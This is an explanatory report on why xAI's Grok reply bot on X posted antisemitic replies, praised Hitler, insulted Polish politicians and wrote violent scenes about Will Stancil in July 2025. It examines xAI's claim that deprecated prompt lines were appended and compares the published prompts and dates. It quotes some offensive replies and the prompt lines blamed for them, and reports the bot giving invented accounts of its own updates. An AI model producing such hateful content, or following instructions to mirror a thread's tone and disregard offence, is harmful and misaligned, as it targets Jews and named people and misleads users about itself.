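# Why Grok posted antisemitic replies in July 2025: xAI's explanation and the outside analyses

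## What did Grok post, and how does the reply bot produce its answers?

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company. xAI launched it in November 2023, and Musk has presented it as an alternative to rival chatbots that he regards as left-leaning. People can use Grok privately in an app or on a website. They can also use it publicly on X, Musk's social network, formerly Twitter. When a user writes "@grok" in a post, an automated account, the @grok reply bot, answers underneath. On Tuesday 8 July 2025, the bot praised Adolf Hitler, repeated stereotypes about Jews, directed obscenities at Polish politicians and wrote violent fantasies about a Minnesota lawyer. xAI switched it off that afternoon. Later that week, the company blamed a software update that had added old instructions to the bot's prompt.

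### The replies of 8 July

The replies that drew the most attention concerned surnames. In a thread about a troll account named "Cindy Steinberg" that had mocked children killed in the Texas floods, the bot remarked on the name: "Every damn time, as they say." CBS News quoted the post after xAI had deleted it. The phrase is an antisemitic meme that people post when someone with a Jewish surname appears in a story they dislike. The bot explained this when users asked. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* collected those explanations, along with replies praising Hitler and the far-right commentator Nick Fuentes.

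One user asked which 20th-century historical figure would best deal with "this problem", meaning Jewish people, and the bot named Hitler, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Asked why Hitler would be effective, it described rounding people up, stripping their rights and using camps. Czopek (2025) reproduced that answer in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Another reply, quoted in Burke's *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal* (2025), referred to Hitler as "history's mustache man". The bot also called itself "MechaHitler", the name of a robot-suited Hitler in the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*, and described that as "pure satire" in a later reply.

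Grok's abusive posts in Polish were political. Notes from Poland, an English-language news site, translated a series of obscene insults, most of them about the prime minister, Donald Tusk, and some about his wife. One post, which called him a traitor who had sold the country to Germany and the EU, had more than 880,000 views before it disappeared. The opposition party, Law and Justice, regularly accuses Tusk of serving German interests, but the bot also insulted Mateusz Morawiecki, a former prime minister from that party. It also gave offensive answers to questions about the party's leader, Jarosław Kaczyński, and the late Pope John Paul II, according to PAP's *Polish deputy PM outraged by tweets published by Musk's AI model*. Grok wrote at least one of the crudest posts after a user asked for an episode from Tusk's marriage in the style of a gangster film.

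The Minnesota lawyer was Will Stancil, a political analyst who often argues with far-right accounts on X. By his count, hundreds of users asked the bot for scenes in which he was the victim of sexual violence or murder, or for practical help in harming him, and it produced many such replies. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok* (2025) reports his complaint that similar requests had not worked two days earlier.

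Any explanation also has to account for the Polish insults and the Stancil fantasies, which have little to do with Jews. Like the Hitler posts, they are crude and taunting, and they closely match what the person asking seemed to want. A cause that would produce only antisemitism, such as a batch of antisemitic training examples, would not by itself explain a gangster story about Donald Tusk.

xAI deleted many of the posts, so the surviving record of 8 July is largely screenshots and press quotations, which favour the most shocking replies. Axios cites Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council, who pointed out that the behaviour was not new and that the bot had used the phrase "every damn time" hundreds of times. He also said, though, that Musk's recent prompt changes had made the behaviour far worse.

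### From a tag to a reply

The bot runs on a language model, which in early July 2025 was a version of Grok 3. The model writes by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to follow all the preceding text. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics and machine learning at George Washington University, told NPR that such models do not "precisely understand" their instructions and are still only predicting the next word.

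The model gets its habits from training. It first learns from an enormous amount of text, which Hall describes as unfiltered online data. For Grok, this text included posts on X. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, training it further on selected examples so that it answers in a certain manner and declines certain requests. After that, the model stays the same from one reply to the next, so any information about a particular thread must be supplied as text when somebody tags the bot.

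1. A user writes a post that includes "@grok". The request can be a long question or as little as "is this real?"
2. xAI's software gathers the posts around the request. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, in *Grok in the Wild*, a study of 41,735 exchanges with the bot, describe a chain of up to four: the post that opened the conversation, the post directly above the request, the request itself and the bot's answer. They rebuilt these chains from public data of August to November 2025 and had no view of xAI's own inputs. But xAI confirmed in its statement of 12 July that earlier posts in a thread had shaped the offending replies.
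3. The software may also fetch other posts or web pages and add them to the pile. This is retrieval, and it lets a model deal with news that appeared after its training.
4. All of this goes to the model together with the system prompt, which *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, a Verge story of May 2025, defines as instructions that the chatbot receives ahead of a user's messages.
5. The model writes a short answer and the account publishes it.

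Retrieval alone can cause a bad reply, as it did a few days later with the next model, Grok 4. According to xAI's account, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the internet and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme. The meme had come from the bot's own posts the week before.

The system prompt is the part outsiders know best, because xAI has posted its prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, since May 2025. Volcengine's *Grok 和 Claude 的 prompt 提示词学习*, a Chinese developer's article, reproduces an early version. In it, the reply bot's prompt is a template with two blanks, one for a user's query on X and one for an "analysis" of the post, prepared in an earlier step. The prompt begins with the task of replying to the query and asks for balance and neutrality. Ten instructions follow, including to answer in the language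 of the query, stay within 750 characters, admit uncertainty and not "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". Another is to treat the analysis as a first-pass internet search whose results are "NOT your beliefs".

That warning points to a weakness in any bot built this way. The model receives the company's instructions, strangers' posts and search results all as text, and only the prompt's wording and its training keep it from adopting the tone and opinions of a hateful thread. The published template is also only a guide to what was running in July. xAI edited it on 6 July, and the live prompt could differ from the public one. Willison found that a line xAI later blamed does not appear in the published history.

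The private Grok chat uses a different prompt from the public @grok bot. The company's GitHub page, now under the name SpaceXAI, covers both, and the early version has a separate text for each. The chat prompt is mostly about tools (search, file analysis, memory of past conversations) and xAI's products, and it includes an instruction to give the shortest adequate answer. It has no line about distrusting the media. A private chat also normally lacks the strangers' posts that surround a public request. xAI stated that the failure affected no other service built on its models. If that is right, the cause was something the public bot had and the private chat did not. It could have been the instructions, the surrounding posts, or conceivably a version of the model that only the bot was using.

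### What can change in minutes

A system prompt is text, and an edit takes effect as soon as the running system loads it. Lucas Hansen, a programmer and co-founder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, says a new prompt can alter a chatbot's behaviour quickly, without a full update (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*). The Decoder, summarising tests by the New York Times, describes prompt edits as a quick and cheap way for xAI to shift Grok's answers. The code that gathers posts, the search tool and any filter on finished replies are just as easy to alter. The gathered posts also change constantly, without any action by xAI.

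The underlying model takes longer to change. Fine-tuning, which involves preparing examples, running the training and testing the result, commonly takes days or weeks, and training a large model from scratch takes months. But once a new version has been trained, a company can switch to it as quickly as it can edit a prompt. So when a bot's behaviour changes overnight, a prompt or code edit is the first thing to suspect, but the company may have switched models instead.

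Because the bot produces its answers this way, its accounts of its own behaviour are very weak evidence. When Stancil asked what had changed, the reply said that "Elon's recent tweaks" had loosened "the woke filters". A reply to a Polish fact-checker said Musk's Friday update had made the bot more "based", internet slang for defiantly un-PC. By early evening in New York, another reply attributed the posts to an error in "an earlier model iteration". The model had no engineering logs. It generated plausible answers from its prompt, the thread and perhaps a search of X, where people were already arguing about Musk's update. Some of those answers may be right, but only because the model drew on what other people had written.

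### Timeline, 4 to 12 July 2025

xAI gives its times in Pacific time (PT) and most of the press uses Eastern time (ET), three hours ahead. *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*, a Verge story of 7 July, timed the weekend edit of the prompt to the minute. For the company's final statement the date comes from Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

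| Date | PT | ET | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fri 4 July | | | Musk announces on X that xAI has "improved @Grok significantly" |
| Sat 5 July | | | The bot posts that Jewish executives dominate the leadership of Hollywood studios (Axios) |
| Sun 6 July | 4:01 PM | 7:01 PM | xAI adds lines to the published prompts, one of them about "politically incorrect" claims |
| Mon 7 July | about 11 PM | about 2 AM on Tuesday | An update to code that feeds the reply bot goes live (xAI) |
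| Tue 8 July | morning | | xAI notices the replies and starts to investigate (xAI) |
| Tue 8 July | about 3 PM | about 6 PM | A reply from the bot blames "an earlier model iteration" (Czopek) |
| Tue 8 July | 3:13 PM | 6:13 PM | xAI disables the reply bot (xAI) |
| Tue 8 July | about 4 PM | about 7 PM | A statement on the Grok account promises to remove posts and to block hate speech before publication (Czopek) |
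| Wed 9 July | | | Musk calls Grok "too compliant to user prompts"; xAI launches Grok 4 |
| Fri 11 July, already Saturday 12 July in Europe | late evening | night | xAI apologises and publishes its explanation (Engadget) |

Hansen, in the Fortune article by Quiroz-Gutierrez, dated the prompt edit to Monday, but Sunday is the better date because it fits both The Verge's timestamp and the Times analysis summarised by The Decoder. NPR reported that xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line on Tuesday but did not give an hour. NPR also noticed that text replies seemed to stop on Tuesday afternoon while the bot went on producing images for a time, so it may not have shut down all at once. The statement at about 4 PM Pacific came after xAI had disabled the bot, and a member of staff presumably wrote it.

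The replies of 8 July came from Grok 4's predecessor. Musk had said on Monday that Grok 4 would arrive on Wednesday, so its launch was not a response to the scandal.

The most important interval is the 31 hours or so between Sunday's prompt edit and Monday night's update. On 8 and 9 July, the press mostly blamed the edit, but xAI blames the update. xAI says the faulty code ran for 16 hours, which is consistent with the start and stop times it gave. The Hollywood reply of 5 July came before both the edit and the update.

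### Where the cause could lie

In the Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to ‘tell like it is’* (2025), Stanford law professor Nate Persily said the larger question was whether the rants came from mass prodding by users or from instructions that were flawed all along. The instructions could be the old lines that xAI says its update added or the ones xAI deliberately wrote that Sunday. The prodding includes both the threads people called the bot into and the requests they made of it. Musk emphasized this prodding in his remark about compliance.

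The model is a third possible cause, either because its training on X and the wider web had made it prone to producing such material or because xAI had recently retrained it. The company's aims are a possible cause underlying all of these. Musk had complained in June that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and had promised to change it, so xAI may have been partly trying to build a bot that gave offence more freely. The last possible cause is weak testing before updates and weak monitoring after them, which let the replies continue for most of a working day.

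These possible explanations can all be true at once. An instruction to match a thread's tone does little harm unless someone supplies a hateful thread, the model is able to produce a hateful reply, and no later step blocks it.

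## What did xAI say had gone wrong?

xAI gave its explanation in instalments between 8 July and August 2025, and it changed along the way. At first the company named no cause. Musk then pointed to the people who had been prodding the bot. Three days after that, xAI published the account that most later reporting relies on, in which an update to its own software had slipped old instructions into the bot's prompt.

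### The first two days

In a short statement posted on the Grok account on the afternoon of 8 July, xAI said it was aware of the posts and was removing them. It said it had also "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", as quoted by CBS News. The company added that it was "training only truth-seeking" and that, with the help of X's millions of users, it could quickly "update the model where training could be improved", a phrase Jewish Insider printed in full.

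The remark about training is hard to reconcile with everything xAI said afterwards. Better training would presumably fix a fault in the model, and the company later denied that the model was at fault. The remark may have been boilerplate, since xAI had switched the bot off less than an hour before. The promise to "ban hate speech" is also unclear. It sounds like a filter that checks each finished reply, but xAI listed no such filter among the remedies it published four days later. Czopek reports that PolitiFact asked the company what steps it was taking and got no answer.

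On 9 July an X user claimed that people had prompted the hate speech. "Exactly," Musk replied, according to Mediaite's *Elon Musk Says Grok’s Hate Speech Came From It Being ‘Too Eager’*. He added that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". Engadget's *Elon Musk is trying to blame Grok's Nazi rants* presents this as an attempt to shift the blame to rogue users. Musk meant users' requests, not the system prompt, and his remark described the bot's behaviour without explaining it. Stancil complained that similar requests had failed two days earlier, so something had made the bot more compliant in the meantime.

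Musk partly filled that gap in another post, where he blamed "a system prompt regression" for letting people manipulate the bot. Programmers use "regression" for a change that breaks something that used to work. In this account, users still manipulated Grok, but a change xAI had made to its system prompt let them do it. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler* quoted the post the day after the Grok 4 launch livestream, so it dates from 9 or 10 July. The same article places Musk's "too compliant" remark in the livestream, but he made it in a post on X.

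### The account of 12 July

The long explanation appeared as a thread on the Grok account. Gold's CNN article, *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, reported it as the company's own words, and Maginative, a technology news site, also treated it as an official statement rather than something the bot had generated. That must be right, because the thread gives times and describes an internal investigation.

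xAI apologized for "horrific behavior" and traced the failure to "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot". A code path is the series of operations a program runs to handle a particular case. "Upstream" means earlier in the process, so the fault was in the software that gathers the posts and assembles the prompt before the model writes anything. Programmers call code "deprecated" when they have marked it as obsolete but not yet deleted it, often because another part of the system might still need it. Deprecated code does nothing until another part of the program calls it, and then it works as it did before.

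xAI's explanation suggests the following sequence, although the company did not set out the steps this way. Late on Monday 7 July, xAI changed the software that prepares the bot's input, which caused it to run an old piece of code. From then on, that code added a block of instructions to every request sent to the model, whatever the user had asked. This would not have required a change to the model itself. xAI used the word "deprecated" for both the code and the instructions, so it is not certain where the old text had been stored.

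xAI's verb for what happened to the instructions was "appended", which means that they joined the existing prompt and did not replace it. For 16 hours, then, the bot presumably ran on two sets of instructions at once, its normal prompt (with Sunday's edit about "politically incorrect" claims, unless xAI had already taken that out) and the old block. Lawler, in *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown*, pointed out for The Verge that the old instructions were separate from the lines xAI had added on Sunday. xAI said nothing about how the two sets might have worked together.

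xAI attributed part of the problem to users' posts, writing that the deprecated code had made the bot "susceptible to existing X user posts", some of them extremist. On this account, users wrote the hateful material and the old instructions made the bot pick it up, which is consistent with Musk's remark about manipulation. xAI also said it switched the bot off on Tuesday afternoon because of "increased abusive usage", a phrase that describes users' behavior rather than the bot's replies.

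### The eleven appended instructions

xAI printed the whole block. It has six general instructions and five more under the heading "Formatting". The table groups them by subject and marks the three operative lines, the ones that xAI held responsible.

| Subject | Instruction, shortened | Operative line? |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Mention any news, backstory or world event related to the post | No |
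| Content | Avoid obvious remarks and simple reactions | No |
| Attitude | Be "maximally based and truth seeking", with jokes where they suit | No |
| Attitude | Tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" | Yes |
| Attitude | Be "extremely skeptical" and do not "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media" | No |
| Manner | Take in the "tone, context and language" of the post and reflect them | Yes |
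| Manner | Reply "just like a human", keep it engaging and do not repeat the post | Yes |
| Limits | Promise users no action, such as writing a thread | No |
| Limits | Give no links or citations | No |
| Limits | Mark guesses as guesses and give reasons for them | No |
| Limits | Answer in the language of the post | No |

Much of this is routine. Together, the instructions describe a bot that would pass for a regular X user, giving opinions and making jokes without citing sources. None of them mentions Jews, Hitler or Polish politics, so by xAI's account that content must have come from the threads or from the model.

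### How xAI picked out three lines

xAI said it had run "multiple ablations and experiments to pinpoint the main culprits". Ablating a prompt means deleting one line, giving the model the same threads again and checking whether the bad replies stop. xAI did not describe its procedure, but it said it had tested the fix by simulating the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies. The same threads would have been suitable for the ablations.

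xAI said the experiments were meant to identify "the specific language in the instructions causing the undesired behavior". That wording presupposes that the instructions were the cause. The experiments separated the harmful lines from the harmless ones. Testing a rival explanation, such as Sunday's edit, would have required another comparison, such as running the same threads with the old block in place and Sunday's lines removed. xAI reported no such test. The closest was its check after the repair, when it had deleted the whole block and ran the threads again "to confirm that the issue was resolved". A clean result would show that the block contributed to the behavior, but not that it could have caused it alone.

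The three operative lines, which Willison reprinted word for word, can go by short names:

- The offence line has the bot tell it like it is, without fear of offending the politically correct.
- The tone line has it reflect the tone, context and language of the post.
- The engagement line has it reply like a human and keep things engaging.

xAI attributed three effects to them. They steered the bot "to ignore its core values in certain circumstances" for the sake of an engaging answer, so that some requests could draw out "unethical or controversial opinions". They also led it to reinforce whatever leanings users had already triggered, "including any hate speech in the same X thread". And the tone line in particular led it to stick to the earlier posts in a thread when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

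These effects overlap a good deal. Suppose someone tags the bot under a string of posts sneering at a Jewish surname. Normally the bot would assess those posts, but with the tone line in its prompt, it also matches their style. The engagement line discourages a refusal, which is neither engaging nor much like what a person on X would write, and the offence line removes one more reason to hold back. The bot's reply then becomes part of the thread, so when the next user asks a follow-up question, the model may have its own sneer as input too, and a worse tone to match. xAI's account does cover the range of the replies, since the same process would produce obscene insults in a thread of angry Poles and violent scenes for people who wanted to see Stancil hurt.

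This explanation fits some exchanges less well. Maginative describes one in which a user asked the bot to identify a person in a screenshot. The bot supplied the name "Cindy Steinberg", an account of what she had supposedly written about the Texas floods, and the remark about her surname. As Maginative reports it, the request had no hateful tone to reflect. Engadget also noted that the bot sometimes produced Nazi references without any prompting. The surrounding posts, which screenshots often cut off, may have set the tone in such cases. But the instruction to mention any related news or backstory also looks relevant, since the bot volunteered so much, and xAI did not include it among the instructions it blamed.

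Somebody at xAI evidently retyped or paraphrased parts of the prompt, so a search of older prompts for xAI's exact wording could miss a match. The line about offence begins "You tell like it is" in the full list but "You tell it like it is" in the list of operative lines. xAI also put quotation marks around an instruction to "follow the tone and context" of the user, although none of the eleven instructions contains those words.

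### The line about the media

The appended block contained a line about not deferring to "mainstream authority or media", but xAI did not include it among the three operative lines. Many readers mistakenly thought xAI had blamed it.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* confuses two sets of instructions. It says an outdated instruction led the bot to mirror extremist posts, then describes the prompt as telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect statements and not to blindly follow the mainstream or the media. The media line comes from the appended block, but xAI did not blame that line. The wording about not shying away comes from Sunday's edit to the published prompts, which xAI's account doesn't mention. The article also doesn't present the tone and engagement lines as separate instructions, although xAI's explanation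 depends most on those two.

The media line was also not new. *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* reported that the reply bot's prompt contained the same wording in May, when xAI first published its prompts. The bot had run with that line for weeks without calling itself MechaHitler, so the line cannot by itself explain why the 8 July failure began when it did. It may still have made the failure worse in combination with the other lines. An instruction to doubt mainstream sources seems more relevant to one of the bot's problems in May, a reply expressing scepticism about the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust.

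xAI also did not list the instruction to be "maximally based" as operative, although most readers would suspect it first and Lawler quotes it next to the offence line when summing up what the update added. Perhaps the replies stayed just as bad when xAI removed it, or perhaps the offence line had the same effect and made it redundant, but only the test results could confirm either explanation.

### Later versions of the story

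Musk complicated this account within a day or so. On 12 July he wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both MechaHitler and a bot that was too left-wing for him. He said he had spent several hours trying to fix this by rewriting the bot's instructions, and he blamed his failure on "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning the underlying model. He promised that a new model would be better. He may have meant the bot's behaviour in general and not the events of that Tuesday. Even so, he was blaming the underlying model just after xAI had traced the cause to code that was "independent of the underlying language model".

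Both statements can be true. The update could have been the only thing that changed, while the model was the reason the change had such ugly results. This distinction became more important with xAI's next explanation. In July, a group of House members had written to Musk, asking, among other things, what in Grok's "training, programming or datasets" had led to the posts, as Jewish Insider paraphrased it. They also asked why a reasonable observer should not conclude that the posts reflected biases embedded in the training data and the model itself. Lily Lim, who had only just become xAI's head of legal affairs according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Names Former Rocket Scientist New Legal Affairs Head* (2025), replied for the company in August.

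Lim called the episode "a bug, plain and simple". She wrote that the update had "inadvertently activated" the old instructions and that the bot had put engagement ahead of responsible behaviour. As examples, she named the line about offence and the line about tone. She described the second as an order to reflect the user's tone "strictly", but that word is not in the original. Her denial went further than the July account, saying that there had been no alterations to "model parameters, training data, or fine-tuning" and that the fault was confined to the layer that connects the bot to X.

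Lim's statement that nobody had changed the model deserves more weight than a post from the Grok account, because it is firm and specific, and false statements to members of Congress can have legal consequences. But it doesn't answer the lawmakers' question, which was whether the posts reflected something already in the model. Her statement could be true even if the model had been prone to such material all along. She also described the underlying model as "designed to stick strongly to core beliefs of neutrality and skepticism toward unverified authority". This is close to the wording of the media line, so xAI was still treating that scepticism as a strength of the product a month after the failure.

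### What xAI did not say

xAI never said who wrote the eleven instructions. Nor did it say who made Monday's update, who approved it or whether anybody reviewed it. It had been readier to point to people before. In February, when the bot's prompt contained an order to ignore sources accusing Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, an xAI engineer, Igor Babuschkin, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. In May, after the bot kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, the company blamed an "unauthorized modification" by someone it did not name. In July nobody had done anything unauthorized, as far as xAI's account goes. An update had had a side effect.

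xAI also did not say when the instructions were last used. "Deprecated" implies that they had once been live. If so, xAI once deliberately ran a bot instructed to match the tone of posts and not worry about offending people, and it would help to know how that bot behaved. Willison could not find the offence line in the history of the published prompts, which goes back only to May 2025. The instructions might be older than that, or xAI might have used them without publishing them. The media line appears in both the block and the May prompt, so the two texts seem related, but this does not show which came first.

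xAI also did not say what the update was for, only that its effect on the prompt was "unintended." Programmers change the software around a model for many routine reasons, and accidentally reactivating old code is a familiar mistake. The incident would look quite different if the update had been meant to change the bot's tone.

xAI published no test data. It did not say how many threads it had replayed, how often the bot produced hateful replies with and without each of the three lines, or whether any such replies remained after it had removed all three. It also did not say how many offending posts there were. The U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which 14 senators and two House members signed on 21 July, reports that Grok used one trope more than 100 times in an hour. The letter asks which tests xAI runs before an update and whether it had seen any warning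 signs beforehand. These questions concern an update of 4 July, the date of Musk's announcement. The letter does not mention the code change of 7 July, although xAI had published its explanation more than a week earlier.

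## Do the published prompts and the dates fit xAI's account?

Others besides the senators looked for the cause somewhere other than Monday's code change. In the four days before xAI published its explanation, most people who tried to explain the replies blamed an instruction that anyone could read on GitHub. xAI then blamed a different instruction, which nobody outside the company seems to have known about. The two sound so alike that readers easily confuse them.

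### Two similar instructions

xAI added the first instruction to the public prompt on the weekend before the replies. This published line told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were "well substantiated". The offence line, which xAI blamed on 12 July, described the bot as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

On wording alone, the offence line matches the replies of 8 July better than the published line does, because it is about the bot's attitude to a group of people and sets no condition. The published line is about claims and asks for evidence, and nobody can substantiate "I am MechaHitler" or an obscene insult to Donald Tusk. But a model doesn't apply a condition as strictly as a lawyer would, and it might treat a thread full of people insisting on a pattern in Jewish surnames as enough evidence.

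The early case for the published line as the cause rested mostly on timing. Peters reported in The Verge's *Grok stops posting text after flood of antisemitism and Hitler praise* that the line had appeared over the weekend and was gone by Tuesday evening. NPR and PolitiFact also pointed to the weekend edit. Reichlin-Melnick, who noticed the deletion, suggested that the line might have made Grok "become Nazi 4Chan", according to *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”*. On 10 July, Willison's "best guess" was that the cause was the published line together with another line from the same edit, about media bias.

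The AI blogger thezvi disagreed, and was "very confident" in *No, Grok, No* that adding the line to the system prompt of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything like this. That judgement comes from experience with other companies' models, so it leaves open whether Grok was more easily affected by the line.

Willison corrected his post on 12 July, after xAI named a different set of instructions, but others did not change their explanation. On 15 July, Field's *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler* still described the bot's responses as escalating after the published changes.

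### What xAI changed on GitHub

Sunday's edit included several instructions. For questions about current events, subjective claims or statistics, xAI told the bot to find sources representing all parties and to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", without repeating this to the user. *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* reported that xAI also told the bot never to mention its instructions unless somebody asked directly.

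Some reports dated the edit to Sunday, but NBC News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, seems to get right-wing update* said only that the changes came "in the past day". The GitHub record shows when xAI posted the text, but the running bot may have received it somewhat earlier or later. These differences hardly matter for the comparison with xAI's account, because the faulty update came late on Monday night.

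Press reports concentrated on what xAI had added, but Wyatt Walls, an X user, doubted that the published line was the cause. In a post that thezvi reproduces, Walls pointed to "a much larger change 2 days ago", in which xAI had removed lines about being cautious with X posts and web search results.

If Walls read the edit correctly, xAI's explanation leaves out the removal of a warning about X posts. xAI's main complaint about the appended instructions was that they made the bot "susceptible to existing X user posts", and removing the warning would also make it more susceptible. One of the cautions Walls meant may be the line in xAI's published May prompt that described the model's search results as "NOT your beliefs". So on Tuesday the bot may have had an old instruction to match the tone of a thread, without the instruction to keep its distance from one. thezvi thought that excessive trust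 in individual posts could explain some of the replies but "obviously" not all of them.

xAI deleted the published line on Tuesday evening, and Peters had confirmed this by 9:50 PM Eastern. The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames "user prompts" for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* says the bot switched to image-only replies after the deletion. The order was probably the reverse, since by its own account xAI had already disabled the bot. If so, the deletion didn't stop the replies. It does suggest that somebody at xAI also suspected the published line that evening, or at least thought it unwise to leave it there.

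The next change came on 11 July, when xAI told Grok to be more independent and to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, which summarises the newspaper's reconstruction. According to the same reconstruction, xAI brought back an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers on 15 July.

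Other readers of the repository give a messier picture of that return:

- Field wrote on 15 July that xAI had restored the line "in recent days", which suggests an earlier date.
- In its report on xAI's apology, The Decoder quoted a revised version of the line with a stricter condition. Claims now had to rest on "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims".
- The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reported that xAI had removed the permission from Grok 3's prompt, while Grok 4's prompt contained it.
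- MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* also found the line in Grok 4's prompt.
- BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reported the opposite, that xAI seemed to have removed the permission on 15 July.

Part of the explanation must be that the repository holds separate files for separate products, so a reader could find the line in one file but not in another. Willison, for instance, links two different changes of 15 July, one of them to a file used only for Grok 4. BusinessGhana's version is the least likely, because it lists the instruction about media bias as new, although xAI had first added it on 6 July alongside the published line. Most of the evidence suggests that the line was back in at least some of the prompts by 15 July.

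| Date (2025) | Change to the published prompts | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| May | First publication; the reply bot's prompt already includes "You are extremely skeptical" | *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* |
| 6 July | Adds the published line and the assumption of media bias | *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* |
| 6 July | Removes cautions about X posts and search results | Walls, in thezvi |
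| 8 July, evening | Deletes the published line | Peters |
| 11 July | Tells Grok to be more independent and to distrust secondary sources | The Decoder |
| By 15 July | Restores the permission to be politically incorrect | The Decoder, Field |
| 15 July | Tells Grok 4 not to take its opinions from Musk, xAI or "past Grok" | Willison |

### The line that GitHub never showed

The offence line is missing from that table because it was never in the repository. After xAI published its explanation, Willison reported that the text "isn't present in the history of their previous published system prompts". In the correction to his earlier post, he said the same of all the instructions xAI had blamed. He concluded that xAI was updating the repository by hand and that this was "clearly not adequate for the job". He wanted xAI to connect the repository to the live system so that every new prompt would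 be published automatically.

If xAI's account is true, we would expect the line to be missing from the file on GitHub. That file is a template, and xAI says obsolete code added the instructions later, while the bot was running. But the line would also be missing if xAI had deliberately used unpublished instructions, so Willison's finding doesn't help much in choosing between an accident and a deliberate change.

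His finding gives more reason to doubt that GitHub shows the instructions the bot is running on. According to NBC News, xAI started publishing its prompts after the "white genocide" incident in May so that users could see when it changed them. Yet by xAI's own account, the bot later ran for 16 hours with eleven extra instructions that were not visible in the repository. *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* had warned on 7 July, before the worst replies, that xAI might have made other changes out of public view.

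This limits every argument based on the edit history, including arguments against xAI. An edit on GitHub is good evidence that xAI wanted a certain instruction in the prompt. It is weaker evidence that the bot had that instruction at a given hour, and no evidence that the bot lacked other instructions. On 12 July xAI promised to publish the reply bot's new prompt, but did not say it would automate publication.

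### The media line since May

Even so, the dates can show whether a suspected instruction was in the prompt at the same time as Grok posted the antisemitic replies. For example, the media line had been in the prompt since May without such replies, which fits xAI's decision to leave it off the list of instructions it blamed.

The appended block's statement that Grok is "extremely skeptical" was already in the May prompt, so anything new on Monday night must have come from the rest of the block, such as the line about offence, the instruction to reflect a post's tone or the words "maximally based".

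The seven quiet weeks don't completely rule out the media line as a cause, because the prompt around it had changed by July. In May the prompt also included the warning about search results. By Tuesday xAI had gone from telling the bot not to defer to the media to telling it to assume that the media's opinions were biased, which Hansen called more aggressive in his comments to Quiroz-Gutierrez. If Walls is right about the removed cautions, xAI had made the bot less likely to trust newspapers and more likely to trust strangers on X. The old line about the media could then have done more harm than it did in May.

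### The Hollywood replies of 5 July

The Hollywood exchange is harder to fit into xAI's account. thezvi reproduces the thread, which began with a viral post saying that films are almost impossible to enjoy "once you know". One user asked Grok what there was to know, and it listed propaganda, "subversive tropes" and anti-white stereotypes. A second user asked whether this was true, and Grok answered yes and mentioned reports from UCLA. A third asked whether a particular group was putting these themes into films, and Grok replied that Jewish executives "still dominate leadership" at Warner Bros., Paramount and Disney. When the same user asked why they would do it, Grok offered theories about Jewish assimilation into American life.

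Axios dates the reply about executives to Saturday, 5 July. *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* supports this date, placing the exchange between Musk's announcement on Friday and the prompt edit on Sunday, then describing other replies as "also on Saturday". The exchange therefore came a day before the published line appeared and about two days before the faulty update.

So Grok could repeat an antisemitic conspiracy theory without either instruction. This counts against blaming the published line, because the Hollywood reply is the kind that line seems to invite, a politically incorrect claim with some studies attached. It also counts against reading xAI's explanation as covering Grok's antisemitism in general, though xAI claimed only to explain 8 July. The two sets of replies also differ a good deal. On Saturday Grok was answering a leading question and, as thezvi points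 out, still attributed the worst claims to "critics", whereas on Tuesday it was taunting people in its own voice. Also on Saturday, it blamed Trump's and Musk's cuts to the weather services for deaths in the Texas floods, adding "Facts over feelings", so it had not simply become a far-right account.

The Saturday replies may not have reflected any change in Grok. In May the bot had already questioned the Holocaust death toll, and Reichlin-Melnick said it had used "every damn time" hundreds of times. Or the replies may have been an early result of the changes behind Musk's claim on Friday that xAI had improved Grok and users "should notice a difference". It isn't clear how much of this was live by Saturday, since Musk also spoke of an upgrade "in a few days".

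A post quoted by thezvi suggests that the bot's behaviour had changed before its published prompt did. Responding to replies in which Grok called the election of more Democrats "detrimental", a user called Grace remarked that the published prompts hadn't changed. Hansen attributed the same reply to the weekend edit. If Grace had looked at the latest version, Hansen's explanation is wrong for that reply, and the cause must be some unpublished change or the bot's choice of sources. Her post is only weak evidence, because thezvi's compilation doesn't give its date.

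### Between Sunday's edit and Monday's update

For about 31 hours, Grok presumably had the prompt lines added on Sunday but not the appended block. If Sunday's edit had been enough to cause the antisemitic replies, Monday's replies should have been much like Tuesday's.

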